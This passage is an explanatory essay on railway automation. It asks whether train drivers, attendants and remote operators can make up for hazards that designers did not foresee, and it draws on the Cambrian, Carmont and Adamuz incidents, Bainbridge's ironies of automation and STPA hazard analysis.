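# Can human operators make up for hazards that the designers of automated trains did not foresee?

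## What automated trains leave to people, and what an unforeseen hazard is

Railway automation transfers train driving from people to equipment. Driving includes keeping to the speed limit, obeying signals, accelerating and braking to the timetable, working the doors, watching the track, and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Equipment took over some of these tasks decades ago, but watching the track and dealing with problems have mostly stayed with people. A railway that automates the rest usually still relies on an operator, who may be a driver in the cab, an attendant on the train, a controller who manages traffic from a control centre, or a remote operator who supervises or drives the train over a data link. The question is whether these operators can make up for hazards that the designers did not foresee.

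### Who is on the train

The industry sorts trains by grade of automation, GoA for short. The definitions below follow Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership.

| Grade | On the train | What that person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver in the cab | Drives, while equipment guards against excess speed | Great Northern trains, England |
| GoA2 | Driver in the cab | Starts the automatic run, checks that the track is clear, takes over in trouble | Waldenburg Railway, Switzerland |
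| GoA3 | Attendant, no driver | May work the doors, can take control in an emergency | EDITA test train, Czech Republic |
| GoA4 | Nobody competent to drive | Nothing | Copenhagen Metro, Denmark |

The English trains have new signalling, but they belong at the bottom of the scale because a driver still drives them. In 2026 Great Northern began using digital in-cab signalling between Welwyn and Hitchin, according to Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026). The system shows the driver instructions on a screen.

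On the 13 km Waldenburg Railway, the driver does less. Once the doors close and the driver authorises departure, the equipment controls the speed and stops the train at the next station. The driver supervises and can intervene. Higgins (2026), in *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*, reports that the Swiss transport regulator has approved the system.

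The GoA3 example is experimental. AŽD Praha, a Czech signalling company, rebuilt a 1970s railbus as a test vehicle called EDITA and ran it on the 24 km line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. Railway Gazette's *Automation* describes the service as a GoA3 demonstration. The person on board watches the systems, works the doors and presses a vigilance button, which regulations require to check that somebody is alert. On the first passenger trip, that person missed the button while explaining the train to reporters, and the safety equipment stopped the train, according to Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways*. A controller at Kopidlno station manages the line, with a backup centre at Dětenice, according to Railvolution's *AŽD's autonomous train runs with passengers* (2025).

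Copenhagen's metro needs no staff on board, but it still needs a control centre. Stene (2018), in *Automation of the rail*, explains that GoA4 operation in general still requires somebody or something to follow the state of the traffic and the line, detect conflicts between trains and issue new schedules. At this grade the nearest operator may be kilometres from the train. That distance is acceptable on metros partly because, as Stene notes, driverless lines generally use closed networks, often underground, where nothing crosses the track. Stene also reports that close to 80% of stations on fully automated metro lines had doors along the platform edge at the time.

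Driverless trains will not always have that protection. Denmark's state railway has ordered 226 GoA4 trains for the Copenhagen S-bane, a suburban network that Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) classes as open rail. The target date for full driverless running there is 2033.

### Protection, operation and perception

Three kinds of equipment do the automated work, and it matters a good deal which of them a given train has.

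Automatic train protection brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or movement limit. In the version of the European Train Control System (ETCS) that links trains and the control centre by radio, the centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a certain point within set speed limits. The train's onboard computer enforces it.

Automatic train operation accelerates, coasts and brakes the train in place of the driver, within the limits that train protection enforces. In a Finnish trial, a train at GoA2 stopped with an accuracy of 30 to 80 cm from speeds of up to 100 km/h (Higgins, 2026, *Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland*).

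Neither protection nor operation monitors the track for obstacles. If a tree falls across the line without tripping a trackside detector, protection will still permit full speed towards it and operation will hold that speed. At GoA2 the driver watches for such obstacles, and AI-based perception is meant to do this without a driver. Kampík (2026), in *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic*, lists the sensors AŽD puts at each end of its vehicle: two cameras with different focal lengths, two lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) and an infrared camera. Neural networks search the sensor data for obstacles, and another module then has to respond to any detection, for example by sounding the horn, braking or informing the control centre.

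Protection and operation are both in passenger service in 2026, on the Waldenburg line and on driverless metros among others. The main-line perception projects in the Czech Republic and Germany are still trials. EDITA ran with passengers from April to early October 2025, for more than 3,000 km and at up to 60 km/h, though the test car itself has no passenger seats and runs as part of an ordinary passenger train. AŽD, its maker, reports that it stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a doe and a car that ignored the stop signal at a level crossing. That doesn't quite agree with the halt over the vigilance button. It also doesn't show how good the perception is, because a list of obstacles the train stopped for would leave out any that it missed. Jackson, in *Research*, gives 2029 as AŽD's target for commercial operation.

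The German project AutomatedTrain used two test vehicles, as described in its handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026). One ran without a driver from a siding to a platform at a test centre, at no more than 40 km/h, and its obstacle detection system could apply the brakes. The other, a Stuttgart suburban train, carried its detection system over the public network in shadow mode, which means the system recorded what it detected but controlled nothing. The supplier's press release, Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, goes further and claims that the project shows fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The tests are a fair start, but the project has not yet let the perception system control a train at line speed on the public network.

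### Three failures on one night in Wales

An unforeseen hazard is a dangerous condition that the designers did not anticipate, so they provided no technical safeguard or procedure for it. It is easily confused with a hazard that the designers foresaw and left to a procedure, or with a known failure that the railway handles by degraded operation, which means running trains under fallback rules after a normal system has failed. An incident on the Cambrian lines in Wales involved all three. The facts here come from *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

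Since 2011 the Cambrian lines have used ETCS, which shows drivers their permitted speed on a screen in the cab. In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Just after 23:00 on 19 October the computer that issues movement authorities restarted itself. It failed to receive the restrictions again from a neighbouring system, as it should have, but the display in the control centre still showed them as loaded. The next morning three trains passed over the line and their drivers reported no problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen, and a technician found that no train on the Cambrian lines was receiving the restrictions.

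The restart, which happened 10 to 12 times a year, was inconvenient but was a known failure with a known remedy. The designers had programmed it as a safe response to conflicting movement authorities. While it lasted, the trains received no authority to move, and staff followed an established process for resuming service. A plainer example of provision for degraded operation is the ordinary speedometer in the cabs, which is there for when ETCS is off and the screen is blank.

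The designers had also foreseen that the restrictions might not load properly. European safety standards called for an independent check of the upload, and the supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended the controllers to make this check by looking at their display. The designers therefore left this hazard to a procedure, which gave the controllers a defined task as part of the design.

Nobody had foreseen that one software fault could drop the restrictions and falsify the display at the same time. The controllers could therefore perform their check perfectly without discovering that the restrictions were missing. Network Rail, which owns the line, and an independent safety assessor were both responsible for reviewing the design documents, but neither spotted the weakness. Engineers on another project later made changes that mitigated it, though RAIB describes this as unintentional.

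RAIB does not sort the events into these three kinds, and the sorting is open to dispute. The designers had listed a failed upload, but not a failed upload that the display hides, so whether a hazard counts as foreseen depends on how specifically one describes it. A useful test is whether anybody had an instruction that would have worked in the actual situation. The controllers had no such instruction. The drivers' case is less clear, because the rule book required them to read weekly notices of speed restrictions. An attentive driver could therefore have noticed a wrong speed on the screen, though no one had written the rule with this fault in mind.

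### When only the machine is surprised

A hazard can also be familiar to people but missing from an AI system's training data. If a storm blows a garden trampoline onto the line, a driver who has never seen one there will recognise it at once and brake. A neural network learns from example images, and if none of them contains a trampoline, or anything much like one, it may fail to detect it.

How much this matters depends on how the detector works. The AutomatedTrain system compares the objects it detects with a digital map of the fixed infrastructure. A detector that treats every solid, unmapped object on the track as an obstacle would not need to identify the trampoline. It would still need to distinguish a drifting plastic sheet from a concrete slab, or the train would have to brake hard for both.

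H, McD and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, distinguish the hazards that a particular system can handle from the hazards that any train must expect on a particular line. A person would have to step in for any hazard that is on the line's list but not the system's. They also ran a small check of how useful existing railway images are for training a detector. They trained a standard image-recognition model on a public railway dataset, then gave it pictures from a British main line, taken 400 m from green signals. The model produced no valid detection. The distance is realistic because drivers should be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before they pass it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 m.

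They called this a minimal check, and they attributed the failure to low image resolution and a dataset that concentrates on other tasks. The check therefore doesn't show what EDITA would miss. But the failure involved a signal, one of the most ordinary objects on a railway, which suggests that the gap between the two lists can include things much less odd than a trampoline.

### Notice, understand, choose, act in time

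To save a train from an unforeseen hazard, an operator must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a suitable response, and carry it out in time. Failure at any step is enough to prevent the rescue, as when a driver mistakes an obstacle for a shadow, or rightly brakes but does so 50 m too late.

The chance of a rescue is therefore a product, in which each factor assumes that the steps before it went well:

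$$P(\text{rescue}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{understand}) \times P(\text{choose well}) \times P(\text{act in time})$$

If an operator had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, an invented figure, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be about 66%. The overall chance can never exceed that of the weakest step, so excellent judgement helps little if the operator rarely notices hazards. At 80 km/h a train travels 22 m every second, so each second the operator takes to notice, understand and choose leaves 22 m less for braking.

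On the Cambrian line, the driver noticed the problem and raised it in conversation with the controller, according to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017* (2018). The technician then worked out what it meant. People often need this kind of exchange to recognise what a screen doesn't show. From earlier interviews with railway staff, H and colleagues concluded that safety depends largely on the interaction between drivers and controllers, and that visual information alone is not enough for a full decision. The intervention worked for trains later that day, but it came too late to protect anyone who might have been at the level crossing that the fourth train had just passed at 80 km/h. There was no accident only because nobody was in the way.

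### What it would mean to substitute

On the weak reading of the question, operators sometimes help, as the Cambrian driver did, and nobody disputes this. On the strong reading, an operator *substitutes* for a safeguard, so the designers may leave a hazard untreated because a person will catch it. That claim requires the person to succeed across all four steps often enough to replace a technical safeguard, which examples of successful rescues alone don't show. The Cambrian case supports the weak reading but fits poorly with the strong one, because four drivers passed over the line and the only report came after the danger. A driver who slowed down from memory and said nothing would have protected his own train but left the next one exposed.

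The strong reading is harder to apply to *unforeseen* hazards, because designers can't decide to leave a particular hazard to the driver if they have never imagined it. But they can stop searching for hazards sooner, or leave out a general defence such as obstacle detection, on the ground that somebody will be there to deal with the rest. In practice the dispute is about such decisions, and people take three positions on it.

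One view is that a person on board is indispensable. The argument is that an open railway produces more kinds of trouble than any designer can list, and that someone on board can see, hear and smell it, walk along the train and look after the passengers.

The opposing view is that safety must not depend on such a person at all. Designers should remove the hazard or make the train fall back to a safe state, usually a standstill, because someone who spends hours watching a reliable machine is a poor safeguard.

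Others would keep a human operator but move them to a control centre, where they would take over by data link when the train cannot handle a situation. It is not settled how much this remote operator should do. In *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation*, Bruzzo, Freda Albanese and colleagues (2024) found that European project documents differ on whether remote driving is only a fallback or also a way to bring trains out of depots and run them over long distances.

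## The case for keeping a person on board

Drivers' unions make this case most often, and they argue for keeping both the driver and a second member of staff, such as a guard. Thousands of British trains already run without that second person. Calfe, the new leader of the British drivers' union ASLEF, wants both on every train. In Newswav's interview *‘Every train should have a second safety-critical person’, says new Aslef boss*, he says it is unreasonable to leave one driver in charge of as many as 1,000 people, perhaps somewhere remote.

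The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) describes train crews as "specially trained for dealing with degraded situations or accidents". Its *Train Crew Campaign* calls driver-only trains dangerous because they give one person too many safety-critical tasks. *ETCS Operational Experience*, which ETF presented with Europe's drivers' unions (ALE), says that workload rises in degraded situations and that drivers need simulator practice in rare, critical ones.

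Unions also exist to protect their members' jobs, which is a reason to check these claims. Dr Bearfield of RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, told Parliament's Transport Committee that driver-only operation is safe wherever companies follow their certified safety management. His evidence counts against the demand for a second person, but it concerns trains that still have a driver. One operator's internal paper partly supports the unions on driverless trains. ASLEF obtained the Transport for London paper, which put the cost of driverless Underground trains at £7 billion and said they would still need a driver aboard for safety reasons, according to Morning Star's *Secret TfL document shows ‘driverless trains’ would be a £7bn waste*.

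### No list of hazards is complete

The best argument for this view rests on the limits of what designers can do, not on how good drivers are. Designers can write a rule, fit a sensor or collect training images only for situations they have thought of in some form, and an open railway keeps producing situations that nobody has thought of. When one occurs, no rule fits it, and the outcome depends on whether someone or something can work out from general knowledge what is going on.

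Such situations can each be extremely rare and still matter together. Suppose that 2,000 kinds of hazard are on nobody's list, and that each turns up somewhere on the network once in 1,000 years. Both figures are invented. The expected number per year is

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 2$$

A designer could defend leaving out any one of the 2,000, and the railway would still meet two of them a year.

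Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, show how rules fail in even a small part of the driver's job, judging whether something near the track will end up in front of the train. A rule that treats objects on the track as more dangerous than objects beside it can be wrong at a level crossing, where a car on the track will usually be gone when the train arrives, while a car still approaching may not be. A rule that treats small objects as safer than large ones could miss a small yellow brake shoe on the rail, which could derail the train. Even a scene with no people in it may be dangerous, since several drivers who saw a picture of an abandoned pram expected its owner to come running back for it. Müller and Schmidt conclude that "no pre-conceived combination of rules will cover all relevant instances".

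Müller and Schmidt doubt that a system that learns from examples instead of following rules would work either. Placing obstacles on the open track causes problems, so researchers often take their images on branch lines, and a system trained on those images may learn the wrong surroundings. Images also leave out much of what drivers know, such as the time of year when people leave a nearby hiking path to gather mushrooms.

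This part of the argument is weaker because Müller and Schmidt tested no AI system and mainly criticize image classifiers that learn to label obstacles. A vast training set of general text and pictures would at least include material about mushroom season. But an interview study can't establish whether a model trained on it could use that knowledge reliably in the time a moving train allows.

The European Union Agency for Railways has published a paper on what it calls automation myths, including the belief that technology can run main-line railways without human involvement. Brandenburger, in *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, compares automation to a job in which the first 70 to 80 percent goes well and the rest takes ever more effort. The percentages are illustrative, not measured. His examples of the harder part include running without full train protection,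 poor object detection, faults that are hard to diagnose, bad weather and sports fans who force the doors open. He argues that human problem-solving, decision-making and communication will remain vital in these situations.

But Brandenburger, a human-factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, wants these people to work remotely and step in when the automation detects that it has reached its limits and calls for help. He says early results suggest that people in this role tire less than drivers who watch an automated train. The incompleteness argument therefore shows that somebody should be able to reason about unlisted hazards, but not that this person should be on the train.

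The best reason for putting operators on board comes from a condition in Brandenburger's own proposal. A train that has to call for help must first detect that something is wrong, and it may fail to detect an unforeseen hazard. On the Cambrian line, the control-centre display showed the speed restrictions as loaded, and the problem came to light only when a driver queried the information on his screen. A person on board can act without waiting for a call, provided that they notice the problem.

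### How drivers judge a scene

Müller and Schmidt mainly wanted to find out how drivers reason about a possible collision. They interviewed 33 German train drivers, all men, with 1 to 45 years' experience. They recruited them through the drivers' union GDL, an online forum, a university participant pool and personal contacts. Each driver looked at 15 still pictures taken from a train's point of view, including pictures of a crowded platform, a child beside the track, sheep and a fallen birch. For each picture, the driver rated the danger, explained the rating, and said what would make the situation more or less dangerous.

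The researchers coded 11,741 statements from the transcripts, an average of about 24 per driver for each picture. Nearly 40% of the statements were about people.

| What the driver mentioned about a person | Share of all statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | 9.6% | A child, a track worker |
| What they perceive, know or intend | 7.1% | Cannot hear the train |
| Where they are | 6.9% | Behind the platform's safety line |
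| How they are moving | 5.9% | Walking away from the track |
| What they are doing | 5.2% | Waiting for a train |
| Clothing, posture and body | 4.9% | Wearing a safety vest |

Only about a quarter of drivers' statements about people concerned who the person was. Drivers commented more often on the person's possible state of mind than on where the person stood. A safety vest suggested somebody who knew the railway, and a raised hand meant that a worker had seen the train and would keep clear. A hood in the rain suggested somebody who might not notice the train, while a hood in bright sunshine made some drivers suspect a suicide attempt. Identity made up about two-fifths of the statements about objects and animals, so a system that recognises and locates objects may work better for these than for people. Drivers also considered the surrounding conditions, above all the speed of their own train.

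This is good evidence that drivers reason this way when asked, but not that their reasoning is right. The drivers sometimes disagreed about what a cue meant, and Müller and Schmidt say they can't tell whether drivers use all these cues at speed or whether using them would prevent collisions. The questions also invited speculation by asking each driver to imagine how the scene might get worse. And the researchers used six drivers' accounts of obstacles and near misses to help choose the pictures, so the scenes were of kinds that the profession already knew. It is plausible that drivers would reason as fluently about hazards that no driver has met, but that is an extrapolation from the study.

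### Hidden tasks and professional opinion

Drivers do some work that is not in their job description, and an automation project can remove it without anyone deciding to. Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues interviewed metro drivers for *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011). According to Müller and Schmidt's summary, these drivers watched platforms for people who needed extra care, including children, passengers with skateboards or wheelchairs, and anyone who seemed drunk, threatening or unable to see well. Müller and Schmidt cite this study and Swedish research by Jansson and colleagues to support the point that drivers also look after passengers and respond flexibly to exceptional situations. They add that the metro study gave anecdotal examples of risk judgements and did not investigate how drivers make these judgements.

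Some metros already run trains with no staff on board, so these tasks don't make unstaffed trains impossible. Doors along the platform edge, for example, greatly reduce the need for someone to judge whether a passenger is about to stumble off it. The finding supports a more modest demand, that designers should find out what drivers actually do before removing them. On open lines without platform doors, designers will have to find other ways to do more of those tasks.

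*Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) reports interviews about automation with eight British railway professionals, including working and retired drivers, route designers and union safety staff. The University of York researchers recruited them through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, and had support from Siemens Mobility, a supplier of automation, so the study had ties to interested parties on both sides. The interviews took place by video call and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. They collected opinions and did not measure how well the participants performed.

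The participants showed little desire to remove drivers and did not think the industry was ready for it, but they welcomed technology that would help drivers read signs and signals. Two of them stressed that a train driver, unlike a motorist, must know the positions of signals and level crossings kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A database can store signal positions quite easily, but it is harder to store the sort of knowledge some of the German drivers mentioned, such as that a tree leaning towards the line has leaned that way for months.

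A few answers fit the union position less well. A retired driver with 50 years' experience said that "the line itself is safe" and that the driver just has to do the job right. He relied on other people to have dealt with the hazards, and did not describe himself as making up for what they missed. A driver with two years' experience called London's Docklands Light Railway "the end-goal of automation", but its trains still carry an attendant, although they have no driver in a cab.

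### Carmont

Drivers were on board in the following two fatal accidents but could not prevent them. On 12 August 2020, a passenger train from Aberdeen to Glasgow turned back because of a reported blockage ahead. Near Carmont, on its way back, it struck debris that rain had washed out of a drainage trench. It derailed at 73 mph, just under the normal speed for the line, and hit a bridge parapet. According to RAIB's *Report 02/2022* (2022), three people died and the other six on board were injured. The builders had not followed the trench's design, and 51.5 mm of rain fell between 6 and 9 that morning (Rail Technology Magazine, *Rail Accident Investigation Branch releases Carmont derailment report*).

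The driver and the controller knew about a blockage elsewhere, but not about the debris. Supporters of keeping a person on board can reply that the two lacked information, so the case is not evidence about the quality of human judgement. Hunter and colleagues take a similar view. They think that detecting the rubble early was impractical and that the problem was not one for anybody in or near the cab to solve.

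The reply holds for the debris itself, but less well for the decision to run at 73 mph. Staff knew about the rain and already knew that something had blocked the line elsewhere. Somebody on the train or in the control centre could have reasoned that another slope might have failed, and slowed the train down. Drivers in the German study reasoned in this way when they said that a recent storm leads them to expect fallen trees. This doesn't mean the driver was careless. A railway can order lower speeds after extreme rain, and a driver without such an order has little reason to depart from the normal speed. But if people are on board to reason about hazards that are on no list, this was an occasion to do so.

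The trench also supports a York participant's complaint that crews depend on how often somebody checks old earthworks. RAIB made 20 recommendations after the accident. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, listed eight of them as still open almost five years later.

### Adamuz

On 18 January 2026 a high-speed train run by the Spanish operator Iryo derailed near Adamuz, in the province of Córdoba. Part of it ended up in the path of an oncoming Alvia train run by the state operator Renfe, and 46 people died. Investigators traced the derailment to a broken rail. In a note of 23 January, CIAF (2026), then Spain's rail accident investigation commission, reported notches in the Iryo train's wheels that appeared to match the break. Three trains that had passed earlier, the first about two and a half hours before the accident, had similar notches.

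The commission's successor, AITAT, later put the break much earlier. A track circuit, which passes a current through the rails to detect trains, had lost voltage at 21:47 the previous evening and never recovered. In the next 22 hours, 47 trains ran over the broken rail, according to OKDIARIO's *47 trenes circularon durante 22 horas por el carril ya roto*. A maintenance system recorded the drop in voltage but could not raise an alarm.

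Neither CIAF's January note nor its March update mentions any driver reporting the break, and AITAT found that the break went undetected while trains continued to cross it. In a commentary, Spain's Real Academia de Ciencias asks whether the drivers of the earlier trains felt the impacts and, if so, reported them at once. The investigators have not published an answer.

However, drivers had complained about the general state of the line. In August 2025 a drivers' union wrote to the track manager, Adif, about severe wear, including where the trains later collided, according to La Nación's *España*. Unions described bumps and uneven track that damaged trains. In June 2026 the investigating judge added to the case warnings that drivers had given about a year earlier, according to Europa Press' *La jueza incluye en la causa de Adamuz (Córdoba) las advertencias* (2026).

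CIAF's notes don't mention the letter, so they don't show what Adif did with it. *Adif defiende que cumplió la normativa* (El Español, 2026) reports Adif's general defence that it followed the rules and that the track defects it had measured did not require immediate action. A complaint about bumps is also much less specific than a warning that one particular weld would fail.

The drivers in the collision itself had almost no chance. In its update of 10 March, CIAF (2026) set out the sequence from the trains' recorders:

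- At 19:43:29 the Iryo train's circuit breaker opened, the first sign of trouble.
- At 19:43:33 a temperature alarm on one of its coaches set off the brakes.
- At 19:43:38 a signal turned red because the derailed coaches had probably damaged a set of points, and train protection began to brake the Alvia from 216 km/h.
- At 19:43:43 the Iryo driver pressed the emergency brake, by which time his train had already slowed to 141 km/h.
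- At 19:43:44 the Alvia's recorder stopped, presumably at the moment of impact, with the train still at 204 km/h.

CIAF found no action by the Alvia's driver. According to El Español's *Los técnicos confirman que el maquinista del Alvia de Adamuz no activó* (2026), the manufacturer CAF counted four seconds of emergency braking and concluded that he had no time to react. CIAF's times give about six seconds. Equipment braked both trains before either driver did, but still too late.

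The lack of information fully excuses the Alvia's driver, but it does much less to defend the claim that people on board can make up for what designers miss, because people are often not told about a hazard that nobody foresaw. Noticing the hazard is one of the four steps to a rescue. The driver had almost no chance of doing so, and good judgement at the later steps could not raise that chance.

The drivers of the 47 earlier trains are harder to assess. The break may have been impossible to feel in the cab, or it may have felt like one more bump on a line where drivers had been complaining of bumps for months. In either case the drivers lacked usable information. If some of them felt an unusual jolt and didn't report it, they made an error of judgement. The wheel marks don't show which of these happened.

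Drivers have done better with other broken rails. Of 44 complete breaks that the investigators counted, track circuits detected 18, staff found 17 and drivers' reports revealed 9, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). The 18 match the 41% detection rate that the transport ministry acknowledged in Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico" de que el sistema no detectara* (2026), although OKDIARIO counts 27 undetected breaks where these figures give 26. By these figures, drivers found about a third of the breaks that the equipment had missed. Drivers sometimes catch a controller's mistake as well, as one did at Urda when he questioned an instruction to run normally. But the count of breaks doesn't include how many trains crossed each one before a driver reported it, and a sensor that measures jolts might detect the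 same breaks.

A broken rail was also a foreseen hazard. A risk document for the renewal of the line's track circuits had rated the lack of break detection "catastrophic" and "intolerable", but the project did not include a remedy. Adif instead relied on people to find breaks through inspections. RTVE's *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía* (2026) reports that the police found Adif had known of the risk since before 1992 and had decided against installing a detection system.

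## The case for removing hazards by design

At Adamuz, the track manager knew that its equipment could miss a broken rail, and it relied on people to find one. The opposing view is that this is a mistake even if the people are good at their jobs, because an operator may well catch a hazard but nobody can count on it. On this view, designers have to exclude the hazard, detect it with equipment or make it harmless by stopping the train, and treat anything else an operator catches as extra protection.

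### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on a human backstop comes from a psychologist who wrote about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting them.
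3. The equipment now does the routine work, so the operator gets less practice. Manual skill fades, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by acting on it and seeing what happens.
4. The operator also loses information. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps a running picture of its state. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to build up that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.
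5. A take-over usually comes when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and is likely to have less.

A driver on a GoA2 line might let the equipment do the braking for months. If it then fails when there are wet leaves on the rails, the driver has to brake by hand in conditions that would be difficult even for someone in full practice.

Asking the operator only to watch doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer makes them faster and from more data than a person could.

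Her advice on emergencies depends on how quickly things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and if no such response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual shutdown is acceptable only where a delay of several minutes is safe. Many railway emergencies allow only seconds to respond, and a train, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop. The case for removing hazards by design is therefore stronger for railways than for most industries.

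Bainbridge still expected people to stay involved in automated systems, partly because automating everything can cost too much and partly because the public may not accept a dangerous system with no human in it. She reasoned from other people's studies and did not measure how often take-overs fail. She warned that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, which counts against relying on design to remove hazards. Designers can't write a specific response to an unknown fault, just as operators can't rehearse one on a simulator. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to the standard remedies of human factors engineering, which include design and automation as well as training and procedures.

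### Sealed lines and the standard for them

Unattended metros go furthest in removing hazards by design. Besides a sealed track and platform doors, they can have sensors that detect intruders and stop approaching trains. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, where every platform has gates that open only when a train has stopped in the right place. The station equipment sends the command to depart only once the gates and the train doors are shut.

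When the equipment detects something wrong, the default response is to stop the train. This is useful because the designers don't need to know the cause. An open railway may produce thousands of kinds of hazard, but these lead to far fewer dangerous outcomes. Suzuki (2025), in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation (STO)*, a master's thesis on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen high-speed line, uses only six, such as a derailment or a train that moves while a passenger is stuck in a door. A circuit that cuts power to the motors unless every door is fully closed works even if a door is open for a reason nobody foresaw.

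An international standard, IEC 62267, helps designers of automated urban lines work through the dangers. By Suzuki's account it lists 67 top-level hazardous situations, based on operating experience, and suggests safeguards for each. For a passenger trapped between the platform doors and the train, the suggestions include:

- emergency stop controls on the train and the platform
- a way to keep the platform doors from closing while somebody is in the gap
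- obstacle detection while the doors close
- a gap too narrow to stand in, or at least as narrow as the designers can make it
- devices that monitor the gap

The standard doesn't specify which of these a line must have. The safety authority decides how much risk is acceptable, so two lines can both follow the standard and protect their passengers differently. Suzuki also points out that the first edition dates from 2009 and that the standard makes no provision for AI-based perception. The standard's list comes mostly from metros, so it may miss dangers that arise at high speed or far from a station.

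The Tokaido Shinkansen gives some idea of what a dedicated track and automatic train protection can achieve. Since it opened in 1964, no passenger on board has died or been injured in a train accident, and in the 2023 financial year it carried about 432,000 people a day. These figures come from its operator, JR Central, which also helped to pay for Suzuki's studies. The term "train accident" excludes the death of a passenger who was caught in a door at departure and a fatal stabbing on board in 2018. The trains also have drivers, so the record can't show how safe the line would be without them.

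### Searching for hazards before they happen

Designers can foresee more hazards by searching more thoroughly. Railways have traditionally used fault trees, which start with an accident and work back through the failures that could cause it, and failure mode analyses, which start with each component and list the ways it could break. Because both methods focus on failures, they tend to miss dangers that arise when everything works as specified. Railways have also tended to analyse trains, signals and other subsystems separately, which makes it easy to overlook how they interact.

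System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw a diagram showing which people and components control which others, and what feedback they receive. For each command, they then ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Suzuki applied STPA to JR Central's plan to run the Tokaido Shinkansen at GoA2 from about 2028. The driver will stay in the cab but will also take over the doors from the conductor. Suzuki examined 20 control actions, found 59 ways in which they could be unsafe, and worked out 11 scenarios in detail. One of them concerns the same gap between platform doors and train:

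| Step in the analysis | What it contains in this case |
|---|---|
| Loss to prevent | Death or injury |
| Hazard | The train moves while a passenger is between the platform doors and the train |
| Control action | The platform attendant gives the driver permission to depart |
| Unsafe version | The attendant gives permission while somebody is in the gap |
| Scenario | A sensor detects a small child, but the attendant sees nobody and ignores the alert |
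| Possible remedy | The attendant must clear the alert on a terminal before giving permission |

The attendant ignores the alert out of habit. Usually, when the sensor goes off, the attendant can also see the passenger, directly or on a monitor. Attendants therefore come to rely on their eyes and pay too little attention to an alert when they see nobody, as happens here because the child is too short to see. Nothing has broken, so an analysis that looks only for broken sensors would miss the danger.

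The example is imaginary, and the remedy is only partial, since an attendant could clear the alert out of habit too. A stricter design would hold the train until the sensor detected an empty gap, but it would also stop the service whenever the sensor was faulty.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it, and another of Suzuki's scenarios is an example. A driver who repeatedly has to brake harder than usual will suspect worn brakes and report them. An automatic system would brake harder and keep stopping the train in the right place until the brakes were too weak and the train overran the platform. Noticing the wear is another of the driver's hidden tasks. Suzuki's remedy is equipment that compares the expected braking with the actual braking and alerts the maintenance staff.

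No method can show that its list of hazards is complete. With STPA, analysts can check every command in their diagram against every category, but Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025), in *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*, point out that the analysis is only as good as the diagram. If the diagram leaves out a cleaner who props doors open, checking it will not reveal the hazards that the cleaner creates. To prove that nothing was missing, the analysts would need a complete list of real hazards to compare with theirs, and with such a list they would not need the method. Remedies also change the system, so Suzuki recommends updating the analysis after adopting one.

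Finding a hazard doesn't guarantee that anybody will fix it. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) analysed the specification for self-driving trains on European main lines. Some of the safety gaps that an earlier project had identified in version 0.3.0 were still there in version 1.0.0. The safety experts on the earlier project had done little more than hand their findings to the designers.

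### The train that ran the wrong way

Critics of the design view can point to the Kanazawa Seaside Line, where a train failed in a way that its designers had not provided for. On 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers and no staff on board was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 20:15. It set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop. Seventeen passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously.

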